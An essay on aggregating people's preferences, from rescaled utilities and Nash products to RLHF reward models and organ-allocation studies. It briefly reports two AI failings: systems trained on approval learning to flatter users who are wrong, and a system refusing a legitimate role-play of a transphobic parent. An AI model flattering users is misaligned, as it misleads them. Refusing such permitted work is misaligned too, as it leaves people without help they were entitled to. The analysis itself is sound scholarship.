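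Equal range avoids this problem because copying an option never changes anyone's best or worst option. Under the variance rule, the clerk could count near-identical options as one, but she would have to decide which differences matter.

Any of these rules stops people from gaining influence by inflating all their numbers, and Aziz lists this among the reasons for rescaling. But people can still gain by misreporting in other ways. If Ann says that culture is worth nothing to her, and the clerk divides by the largest entry, culture falls from 2.67 to 2.00 and health wins with 2.43. If Ben then says that health is worth nothing to him, the two programmes tie at 2.00, and the clerk has lost the information about strength of preference that made adding better than voting.

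Aziz also gives a reason to care about rescaled totals that requires no comparison between people. If an option has a fraction α of the highest possible total, no other option can multiply everyone's utility by more than 1/α, whatever units they use. Health has 91% of culture's total, so no alternative could raise everyone's utility by more than about 10%. This guarantee is weak, though. The rite has only 37% of culture's total, but no alternative would be better for everyone, because the rite is Dee's favourite.

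### Which options set the scale

Suppose a councillor proposes a bypass through Ben's garden. Ben values it at −93 and everyone else values it at 0, so everyone prefers both health and culture to it, and the town will not build it. But Ben's scale now has to run from −93 to 7, so his preference for culture over health shrinks from 4/7 of his range to 4/100. Health rises to 2.96 points while culture stays at 2.67, so merely proposing the bypass makes health win.

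Arrow called the zero-to-one scale "extremely unsatisfactory" for this reason in 1951. In *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2026), Gonczarowski and Segev avoid the problem by setting the scale with the Pareto frontier, the set of Pareto-optimal options and gambles. Everyone prefers the health programme to the bypass, so the bypass isn't on the frontier. It therefore no longer affects Ben's scale, and culture wins again. But if Ann slightly preferred the bypass to the health programme, it would be her favourite option, which would put it on the frontier. Ben would then again lose most of his influence over the choice between health and culture.

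Gonczarowski and Segev use this scale both to rank the options and to measure how inefficient each one is, by the average loss of rescaled utility compared with the best option. They show that six conditions determine everything about the measure except its unit, which is the same for all cases. In the town, the average loss is about 0.06 if the clerk funds health and 0.42 if she funds the rite, so the rite is exactly seven times as inefficient. The town should therefore be indifferent between a guaranteed health programme and a gamble with a one in seven chance of the rite and a six in seven chance of culture.

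They apply the measure to a method in which people take turns, in random order, picking from a set of objects. No other method that uses only people's rankings and gives them no reason to lie has a worst-case loss more than 28% lower.

Relative utilitarianism also ignores strength of preference when there are only two options. Everyone who isn't indifferent gives 1 point to one option and 0 to the other, so the rule becomes a majority vote. If the town had to choose between just health and culture, it would be back to the tie that adding was meant to break. Majority votes between pairs of options can also form a cycle. Suppose Ann ranks health first, culture second and a park third, Ben ranks culture first, the park second and health third, and Cal ranks the park first, health second and culture third. Then health beats culture, culture beats the park, and the park beats health. Cotton-Barratt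 and colleagues show that any method of this kind that resets the scale for every decision can produce such cycles.

Peitler and Schlag give another reason for a wider scale, using a story from David Pearce. A town must choose between two outcomes for five kindergarten children. In one, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of a painful illness. In the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the scale covers only these two outcomes, the extra toys win by four points to one. But if it also covers outcomes in which each of the other children dies, losing one toy becomes a tiny fraction of each child's range, and the town saves the sick child.

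So the clerk might rescale everyone's utilities over everything that could happen. She has to decide which futures are possible, and her choice can determine the result in the town. Suppose she counts each resident's own death. Ann, Ben and Cal put it at −900, while Dee, who expects to go to heaven, puts it at only −100. Culture then gets about 0.02 points and the rite gets 0.9, so Dee gets the town's money under the same scale that saved the sick child. Suppose instead that the clerk counts the salvation of everyone who has ever lived, which Dee values at 9 million. The rite is then about one ten-thousandth of Dee's range, and culture wins. But if Dee fell ill and needed expensive treatment, her hope of universal salvation would shrink her claim to that treatment just as much.

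Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would average over all the choices that might arise, giving more weight to the more likely ones. This is more sensible than setting the scale by the most extreme future imaginable. But Dee and Ann disagree about what is likely, so the clerk would again need a credence about souls.

The clerk also has to choose when to set the scales. Suppose the council saves Cal's house from demolition after he has spent years hoping it would. If she resets the scales the next morning, Cal has only small matters left to care about, and she stretches them to fill his whole range. If she never resets the scales, she will keep using a record of what people wanted long ago.

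### People with more at stake

Relative utilitarianism assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake over the options that set the scale. Suppose Dee's 900 is for a dialysis machine that will keep her alive, instead of the rite. The calculation over the town's own options is the same. The machine gets 1 point and culture gets 2.67, so the town funds culture and Dee dies.

The rule also magnifies weak preferences. A resident who hardly cares what the town does, but slightly prefers concerts to nothing, gives culture a full point, as much as Dee gives the machine.

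People who think comparisons between people are meaningless may accept this. Pivato argues that at least rough comparisons are possible. If Zara and her family are healthy and safe while Juan and his family are dying of a haemorrhagic fever, it is hard to deny that Zara is better off. It may be impossible to say who is happier when two people's circumstances are similar, but many public decisions don't require such precision. A government can see that disaster relief matters more to the victims than a small tax does to the people who pay it.

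In one version of Pivato's model, society ranks one option above another only if the first has a higher total on every utility scale that fits these rough comparisons. Suppose everyone agrees that staying alive matters at least ten times as much to Dee as concerts matter to Ben. The dialysis machine is then worth at least 70 points on Ben's scale, and it beats culture on every scale the clerk might use. The clerk has no such agreement about the rite, and she may think that Dee's person weight could reasonably be anywhere between 1/1,000 and 1. The rite wins if the weight is above about 1/56 and loses if it is below, so the model produces no ranking.

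The clerk could use rough comparisons where they are clear and equal ranges elsewhere. This treats the medical and religious cases differently for a good reason, because a doctor can confirm that Dee will die without the machine. But the clerk is then relying on evidence about Dee's needs as well as the strength of her preferences, and the model leaves the religious question open. Dee might complain that the town recognises large stakes only in this life.

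### Trimmed means and medians

The clerk could also leave people's units as they are and remove extreme numbers from the calculation. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) proposes this for someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. The usual method multiplies each theory's value for an action by the person's credence in the theory, then adds the results. A theory that she barely believes can then determine the choice if the stakes are high enough under that theory. This problem is called fanaticism, and Dee's 900 has the same effect.

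Their example is a firefighting robot that has time to help in only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room. Four people live in the left-hand room, with a 50% chance that they are at home. Under a utilitarian theory, the left room scores −1 and the right −2, so going left is slightly better because the robot would save two people on average. Under a theory of strict duties, the robot must save the person it can see, and the left room scores −10,000 and the right −1,000. The robot's credence is 0.99 in the utilitarian theory and 0.01 in the other. The weighted sums are about −101 for the left room and −12 for the right, so the robot goes right because of a theory in which it has almost no confidence.

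Rescaling the theories would prevent this, but Szabo and colleagues assume that the theories are already on a common scale and that the difference in size is real. They point out that some people regard a ban on torture as absolute, even if torture could prevent a catastrophe. They therefore don't rescale the values, and instead ignore the most extreme ones. A trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest values, up to a fixed share of the total credence at each end, and averages the rest. If the share is 10%, the strict theory drops out, and the robot goes left. A median uses only the middle value, or the middle two.

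They call a rule k-fanatical if, whatever theories a person starts with, someone could add new ones with a total credence of at most k that would then determine her ranking. The ordinary weighted sum is k-fanatical however small k is. Trimming a given share at each end protects against theories whose total credence is no larger than that share, but not against theories with more. The median isn't k-fanatical for any k below a half.

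In the town, the residents take the place of the theories, and each has a quarter of the weight. The entries for health are 1, 3, 5 and 6, so the median is 4, and the median for culture is 4.5. The entries for the rite are 0, 0, 0 and 900, with a median of 0, so culture wins. A trimmed mean that removes a quarter of the weight at each end gives the same three figures. If it can remove only a fifth at each end, it removes no entries, because each has a quarter of the weight, and the rite wins with an average of 225.

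Trimming can therefore let one extra person change the score a lot. In a town of 1,000, trimming 1% at each end removes the ten highest entries. Ten people like Dee would add nothing to the rite's score, but an eleventh would add her full 900 points.

Medians also depend on the units. Dividing Ben's entries by 10 gives (0.3, 0.7, 0), which represents the same preferences. The median for health is then 3 and the median for culture is 2.5, so health wins. The method protects the town against one enormous number only if the ordinary numbers are already comparable.

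The median can ignore someone even when helping her would leave nobody worse off. If a visiting priest offered to perform the rite free of charge, the rite's median would be 0, the same as doing nothing. Dee would badly want the town to accept and nobody else would mind, yet the town would be indifferent, which violates the Pareto principle.

The result would be the same if Dee needed a dialysis machine, because the entries would still be 0, 0, 0 and 900. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with moral theories. If one theory has more than half the credence, the others have no effect on the median, however high the stakes are under them. Szabo and colleagues suggest trimming a moderate amount as a compromise. That may be reasonable for theories, since a person can decide that a theory she barely believes deserves little attention. It is harder to justify for people, because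 Dee is no less likely to be real than Ben, and a minority can have urgent needs, which trimming by size alone removes along with the fanaticism.

### Multiplying instead of adding

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems that doesn't depend on the units of anyone's utilities. It chooses the option with the highest product of people's gains in utility over a fallback, which is what happens if they reach no agreement. If Dee multiplied all her utilities by 100, every product would also be 100 times as large, so the ranking of options would stay the same.

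If the fallback is to fund nothing, health has a product of 6 × 3 × 5 × 1 = 90, and culture has 4 × 7 × 5 × 1 = 140. The rite has 0 × 0 × 0 × 900 = 0, so culture wins. A gain of zero for anyone makes the product zero, however much the others gain. If Dee put 0 on health and culture, all three products would be zero and the town would have no basis for choosing.

The method works better if the town can divide its budget. Let each resident's utility from a programme rise in proportion to its funding, and let s be the share that goes to culture, with the rest going to the rite. Health gets nothing at the best division, because moving money from culture to health would lower the product of Ann's, Ben's and Cal's gains. Ann then gains 4s, Ben 7s, Cal 5s and Dee s + 900 × (1 − s), so the town should maximise

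140 × s³ × (900 − 899s)

The highest value is at s = 2,700/3,596, so culture gets about 75% of the budget and the rite gets about 25%, roughly Dee's share of the population. The rite would still get about 25% if she put 9 million on it instead of 900.

A weighted sum would divide the money like this only in a tie. As *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains, maximising a weighted sum picks the point on the Pareto frontier where the slope matches the person weights. Here, the frontier between culture and the rite is a straight line, so unless the weights match its slope exactly, the whole budget goes to one programme. If Dee's person weight rises slightly above 1/56, all the money moves from culture to the rite. The Nash product avoids this jump, and it seems a fairer way to divide money between people who disagree about what the money is for. Aziz notes that Spliddit,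 a website for dividing goods fairly, used a method based on the Nash product.

But the product doesn't satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions. Suppose the budget can't be split and the clerk considers a lottery with a 75% chance of culture and a 25% chance of the rite. The product of the residents' expected gains is about 13,300 for the lottery, compared with 140 for culture and 0 for the rite. The product therefore ranks the lottery above both of its possible results, which expected utility theory rules out. Diamond might have welcomed this, given his example of a coin toss for a single car.

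The fallback can matter more than anyone's preferences. If the town will fund the cultural programme again unless the residents agree on something else, culture keeps the whole budget, because Ben already has his favourite and would lose from any change. If the fallback is the rite, it gets the whole budget for the same reason, since Dee would lose from any change. Some versions of the method use a fallback that everyone would regard as terrible, such as the death of the whole community. But the clerk would then have to ask Dee how bad that would be, and her answer would depend on what she expects to happen afterwards.

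A method that ignores units also ignores how much each person needs what they want. If Dee's 900 were for a dialysis machine that the town could only buy whole, maximising the product would still select the same lottery, and she would have about a one in four chance of survival.

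## Aggregated preferences in trained AI systems, from 2017

The rules for rescaling and capping all start from numbers that the residents wrote down. Companies that train AI systems on human feedback usually collect simpler data, by showing people two answers to the same request and recording which one each person prefers. Paul Christiano and colleagues published an influential version of this method in 2017, and developers later applied it to language models, the systems behind chatbots.

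The developers fit a reward model, a program that scores each answer, to predict people's choices. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this method treats disagreement as noise, as if everyone were trying to report the same judgement. When people really want different things, the scores have to combine their preferences somehow. An and Du (2026) add in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that such methods amount to specific voting rules even when their designers mean to stay neutral.

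### How a reward model counts people

Most reward models use a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B has the score r_B, the predicted chance that someone prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

Suppose the town clerk trains a reward model on the residents' comparisons of the three programmes. Ann, Ben and Cal prefer health to the rite and Dee prefers the rite, so health wins 75% of those comparisons. Culture also wins 75% of its comparisons with the rite. If indifferent residents choose at random, health and culture each win half of the comparisons between them. The model fits these figures exactly by giving the rite a score of 0 and the other two programmes about 1.1 each. The 1.1 comes only from the three-to-one split, so it would be the same if Dee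 had written 2 or 900 million instead of 900.

In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when people differ in ways that aren't captured in the reward model's input, a standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. In a Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for each option they rank below it and half a point for each one they rank equal to it. In the town, health and culture get 5 points each and the rite gets 2.

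When the model fits the comparisons as well as possible, it predicts exactly as many wins for each answer as the answer really had. Otherwise, raising or lowering an answer's score would improve the predictions. Against the same rivals, a higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answer with the most real wins must have the highest score. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The result is exact only in the idealised case where the developers have unlimited comparisons and the model can give every answer its own score.

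A reward model therefore discards Dee's 900 without anyone having to judge her belief, but it also discards the strength of every other strong preference. A dialysis machine in place of the rite would also get 2 points. Health and culture tie, as they would in a vote.

A Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable. Suppose three of five residents rank health first, culture second and the rite last, while the other two rank culture first, the rite second and health last. With two points for each first place and one for each second, culture gets 7 points, health 6 and the rite 2, so culture wins although three residents prefer health. Critics complain that the rule can favour bland options over ones people either love or hate.

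The next stage of training can shrink a minority's influence further. In the idealised case, it multiplies the system's chance of giving an answer by e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly training favours high-scoring answers, and then rescales the chances to add up to 1. Suppose an untrained system would recommend each of the town's programmes a third of the time. Training with β = 1 reduces the rite to one recommendation in 7, and training with β = 5 reduces it to one in 487, although a quarter of the residents want it.

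Many developers also simplify the data before fitting the scores, by recording only which answer the majority preferred, even if one person in four disagreed. The rite then loses every comparison, and the scores are the same as if Dee had not taken part.

### The strength of a preference

Comparisons could reveal something about how strong a preference is, because people hesitate over close decisions. If each resident's own choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, someone who prefers one programme by 1 point picks it 73% of the time, and someone who prefers it by 10 points picks it 99.995% of the time. Beyond 10 points, there is almost no hesitation left to measure, so a lead of 900 looks the same as a lead of 10.

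Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each prefer culture to the rite by 4 points. If Dee prefers the rite by 10, culture has the higher total, by 12 points to 10. If she prefers it by 900, the rite has the higher total. But the rite wins about 26% of the comparisons in both cases. Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem is general: unless people's choices respond linearly to differences in value, the same win rates can come from populations that would gain most from different answers.

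Researchers measure the damage by distortion, which is the highest total utility available divided by the total that a method achieves, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. Gölz and colleagues studied it for people whose utilities all range from 0 to 1, using a number η for how reliably they pick the answer they like better. When η is large, picking the Borda winner can have a distortion of about η or more, and no method that asks each person for a single comparison can guarantee less than about half of η. The guarantees get worse as people's answers become more reliable, because people who always pick the answer they like better give no clue to how much more they like it.

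A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches that lower limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons, and it doesn't use scores. In the cycle of majority votes between health, culture and a park, it gives each option a one-in-three chance. In the original town, any mixture of health and culture would qualify, but none that included the rite would. The guarantee also assumes that everyone's scale is the same length.

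If each person makes only one comparison, the clerk can't tell a town where nobody minds which programme wins from one split into two passionate halves. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart. How long people take to answer can also help show how strongly they feel. Both methods seem more promising for ordinary preferences than for a weight like Dee's, since she would answer quickly and consistently whether her number was 90 or 900.

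In practice, reward models can violate even the Pareto principle, ranking one answer above another that everyone prefers. A model has to score answers it has never seen, so it relies on features that many answers share. As a crude example, suppose it can score answers only by length. Everyone's favourite of three answers is by far the longest, but everyone prefers the shortest to the middle one, which is a few words longer. The model learns that longer is better, so it ranks the middle answer above the shortest. Ge and colleagues proved that such failures can occur for a wide range of fitting methods when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features.

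### Weights for kidneys and hearts

Some researchers have instead tried to learn how much weight people give to particular goals, and then built those weights into a system that makes decisions. Organ transplants are a natural case because there aren't enough organs, so somebody has to rank the patients.

In a kidney exchange, patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors with one another. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and sometimes several sets tie. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) builds on an earlier study of how to break these ties. In that study, Freedman and four colleagues asked 100 people online which characteristics of patients morally ought to matter. The most popular answers concerned age, healthy behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then chose between eight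 imaginary patients, two at a time. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and either had skin cancer in remission or were otherwise healthy.

The researchers pooled all the choices and fitted one Bradley–Terry score to each patient. On a scale where the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, an otherwise identical heavy drinker scored 0.103, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer scored 0.003. These scores measure how consistently people chose one patient over another, although they look like goal weights. The gap would have been just as large if everybody had preferred the younger patient only slightly but chosen that patient every time.

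Freedman's later version preserves people's disagreement by estimating how weights vary across the population. Whenever a new patient and donor join, it draws a set of weights at random and uses it to rank the people who might receive the donor's kidney. In 50 simulated runs of five years each, the typical transplant went to a patient ranked 3.24 out of 8 by the weights drawn for it, compared with 3.66 using the single pooled score and 4.06 using equal weights. All three methods found a match for about 62% of patients. The improvement in rank is partly built in, because the new method is designed to satisfy the same randomly drawn weights that are used to evaluate it.

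If the clerk borrowed this idea, she could set each year's budget using one resident's goal vector, drawn at random. The rite would get the budget about one year in four, whether Dee had written 900 or 9. This gives a minority some influence without letting anyone dominate by writing a large number. It works best for decisions that recur often, because a patient who needs dialysis this year can't wait for a later draw.

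Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that people should say what they want the whole system to achieve, rather than which patient should get an organ, and that a computer should work out how to achieve it. Each of their questions shows two possible sets of results for the United States, covering six outcomes: life years gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who get a transplant within a year, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, and the distance that hearts travel. The respondent picks one set or says it is too close to call. An algorithm infers a goal vector with six entries from her answers.

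Twenty-six people from academic communities finished the survey, answering about 40 questions each, and the researchers excluded people who gave up early. The inferred weights correctly predicted 76% of the answers to ten further questions, or 80% when answers that were too close to call were excluded. Thirteen respondents had also explained their choices in words, so the researchers gave those explanations to language models to see if the models could predict better than the weights. The models were right at most 79% of the time, compared with 82% for the weights.

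On average, respondents put 0.37 of their weight on life years gained, 0.28 on survival while waiting and only 0.04 on distance. The researchers then trained an allocation policy to maximise the combined objective and tested it on records from April to December 2019. It achieved 95% of the value possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current American policy. A rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most life years achieved 92%, so most of the improvement came from pursuing that one goal rather than from including the other five.

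Zilberstein and colleagues combine the respondents' goals by dividing each goal vector by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and averaging the results. Ann's vector becomes about (0.83, 0.55, 0) and Dee's becomes almost exactly (0, 0, 1). The town's average is about (0.48, 0.55, 0.25), so culture ranks first, and it would take three people like Dee to change that.

An appendix mentions making each person's weights add up to 1 instead. The choice makes no difference for a single respondent, but it can for a group, where sums again favour people who care about one thing. With two people like Dee in the town, the rite loses to culture by 0.40 to 0.44 if the clerk uses lengths, and wins by 0.40 to 0.32 if she uses sums.

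Nobody in the heart study could have written a 900 for souls, because the researchers chose the six outcomes with clinical experts, and hospitals can measure all of them. The fixed list kept out the kind of preference that the clerk has been trying to exclude with rules about evidence. Almost all the respondents' preferences were also external, since they were judging what should happen to other people. Dworkin's rule would have left hardly anything to add up in either transplant study. This seems to count against the rule, because somebody has to decide who gets a heart, and the patients' own wishes all conflict.

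### What people ask for in their own words

Comparisons and fixed lists of options don't let people say what they mean. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 short written answers in which people from 75 countries described how an AI system should behave. One researcher sorted the answers by the values they mentioned, and a second checked a tenth of them.

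Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. Friendliness and care came next with 23%, followed by usefulness and politeness with 22% each and safety with 21%. Religion rarely came up, and the researchers coded only five answers as asking for devoutness. But the answers averaged 40 words, so they show what came to mind first rather than what people would refuse to give up, and a believer like Dee might easily have asked for accuracy and good manners.

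People who asked for truth often wanted different things. Some wanted cited sources or expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument, and others wanted facts that were unpopular or politically incorrect. A system that follows the experts will sometimes disappoint the last group, although a tally would count them as wanting the same thing as those who asked for expert consensus.

People disagreed on other matters. Of the 15% who mentioned whether a system should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Of the 11% who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them, often as censorship. One person had tried to rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent and was frustrated when the system refused to play the parent. That strong and well-justified preference would count in pooled comparisons as one vote among many for fewer refusals.

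Respondents also attached conditions that a comparison between two answers can't express. They asked for no abusive language unless the user requests it, or for a system that never sounds human unless someone wants it to.

Some of these conflicts don't need a collective decision. Developers can train separate reward models for different groups, or adjust one system to each user, so that someone who wants a warm companion and someone who finds that creepy can both have what they want. Halpern and colleagues mention a worry that people will hear only what they already believe. A more basic limit is that this works only for things people can have separately, such as an assistant that shares Dee's faith, and not for the town's single budget.

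### Preferences that developers shouldn't pass on

Even a perfectly accurate measure of what people want might be a bad training target. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that developers should deliberately leave out some widespread preferences. They propose that a system should pursue competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, while remaining factually accurate, honest and respectful of the law. If it meets these requirements, it can adapt to local manners and to the many reasonable ways of trading one value against another.

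Kazeev and Phan's best evidence concerns flattery. People say they want accurate answers, but they tend to rate answers that agree with them above answers that correct them. Systems trained on those ratings learn to agree with users who are wrong. Hiring professional raters doesn't solve this, because raters take confidence and fluency as signs of quality on subjects they don't know well. Kazeev and Phan would therefore check accuracy against forecasting scores and real outcomes, without considering approval.

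The limits on lying are absolute, at least in principle. A system may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial, however many sales it would bring. Nor may it tell a patient a comforting lie about a treatment, even if false confidence would make the patient more likely to take it. If honesty were only one goal among several, a large enough benefit would outweigh it. A constraint instead rules out the lie before the system weighs its goals.

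Like informed preferences, the floor deals well with the man who wants the town to buy a useless medicine, but it helps much less with Dee. Kazeev and Phan want to test accuracy against something outside people's opinions, which nobody can do with a claim about souls. An honest system could only refuse to say that the rite works. Kazeev and Phan also accept that when people dispute the goal itself, choosing it is a legitimate trade-off between values. Whether to spend public money on souls or concerts looks like this sort of dispute, so the clerk would face the same problem as before.

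Kazeev and Phan present the floor as a summary of what people would want on reflection, a claim similar to the one behind coherent extrapolated volition. The written answers only partly support it. About half of the respondents asked for truthfulness without prompting, but they disagreed about whom to trust. One objection Kazeev and Phan answer is that the floor is itself a product of one culture, and their own example shows why people raise it. In some places, people regard small bribes as an ordinary way of getting things done, and a system that followed local preferences would help to arrange them. Refusing is surely right, but it means the designers have overruled the people they serve.

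In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject matching preferences as the aim, but propose a different remedy. They want AI systems to follow norms that suit the systems' roles and that people with different values could all agree to. In the town, the residents might agree that anyone may hold a rite in the public hall at her own expense, and that public money pays only for things everyone can use. As with Goodin's mutual restraint, Dee would gain from this only if another sect might want the money. The town would use the norm to set its budget, without comparing her 900 with Ben's 7.

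Kazeev and Phan reply that if enough of the people making such an agreement want to mistreat someone, the procedure may approve the mistreatment. This objection applies to real negotiations, where a majority can be cruel. It is weaker against a standard of what everyone could reasonably accept, because the victim wouldn't accept being mistreated. But someone then has to judge what is reasonable, so the two proposals differ less than they first appear to.

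Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs were false. Kazeev and Phan think this is an improvement, though people's existing opinions can still influence their answers. Dee could answer easily, and her answer would reveal her stake, but the clerk would still need a credence to go with it.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls for richer models of value than rankings or utility functions. Such a model might treat Dee's faith as something other than a very strong taste, which would answer part of Sen and Williams's complaint about reduction. It would also make people's values harder to add up, since they would no longer all be expressed as the same kind of number.

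### Who controls the count

Every method of collecting preferences gives somebody a chance to steer the result. With a Borda count, voters can do this by misreporting their rankings. In the town of five, culture beat health by 7 points to 6. If the three residents who prefer health pretend to rank culture last, culture drops to 4 points, the rite rises to 5, and health wins with the same 6 points as before.

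The person who writes the options has even more power. Suppose the residents are honest, but the clerk lists four versions of the cultural programme that differ only in ticket colour. Health then gets 15 points and each version of culture gets 14.5, so health wins again.

This can happen by accident when developers train a language model. The answers that people compare usually come from a language model too, and many of them are the same answer in slightly different words. Procaccia and colleagues have proposed a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. It would put culture back in first place if the clerk counts all four versions as one programme. But someone who wanted a particular result could get it by adjusting the definition of similarity.

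Developers can also train a voting or auction rule to resist lies by searching for false reports that would benefit the person making them and penalising the rule for each one found. An and Du warn that a weak search misses some of these reports, so the rule looks safe during training but fails when someone searches harder. They list resistance to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

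People who design surveys influence the result before anyone votes. In the kidney study, the public asked for healthy behaviour to count, and the researchers used drinking to represent it. If they had chosen exercise or diet, different patients would have lost ties. In the study of written answers, the two researchers agreed only moderately on which values an answer expressed, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They weren't trying to favour anyone, but a company with a commercial interest in the result would have the same freedom to interpret, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had interpreted the answers honestly.

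Publishing the raw answers and the rule would let other people repeat the calculation, as the residents can with the raw sum. But they couldn't tell from these which options the clerk had considered and left off the list.
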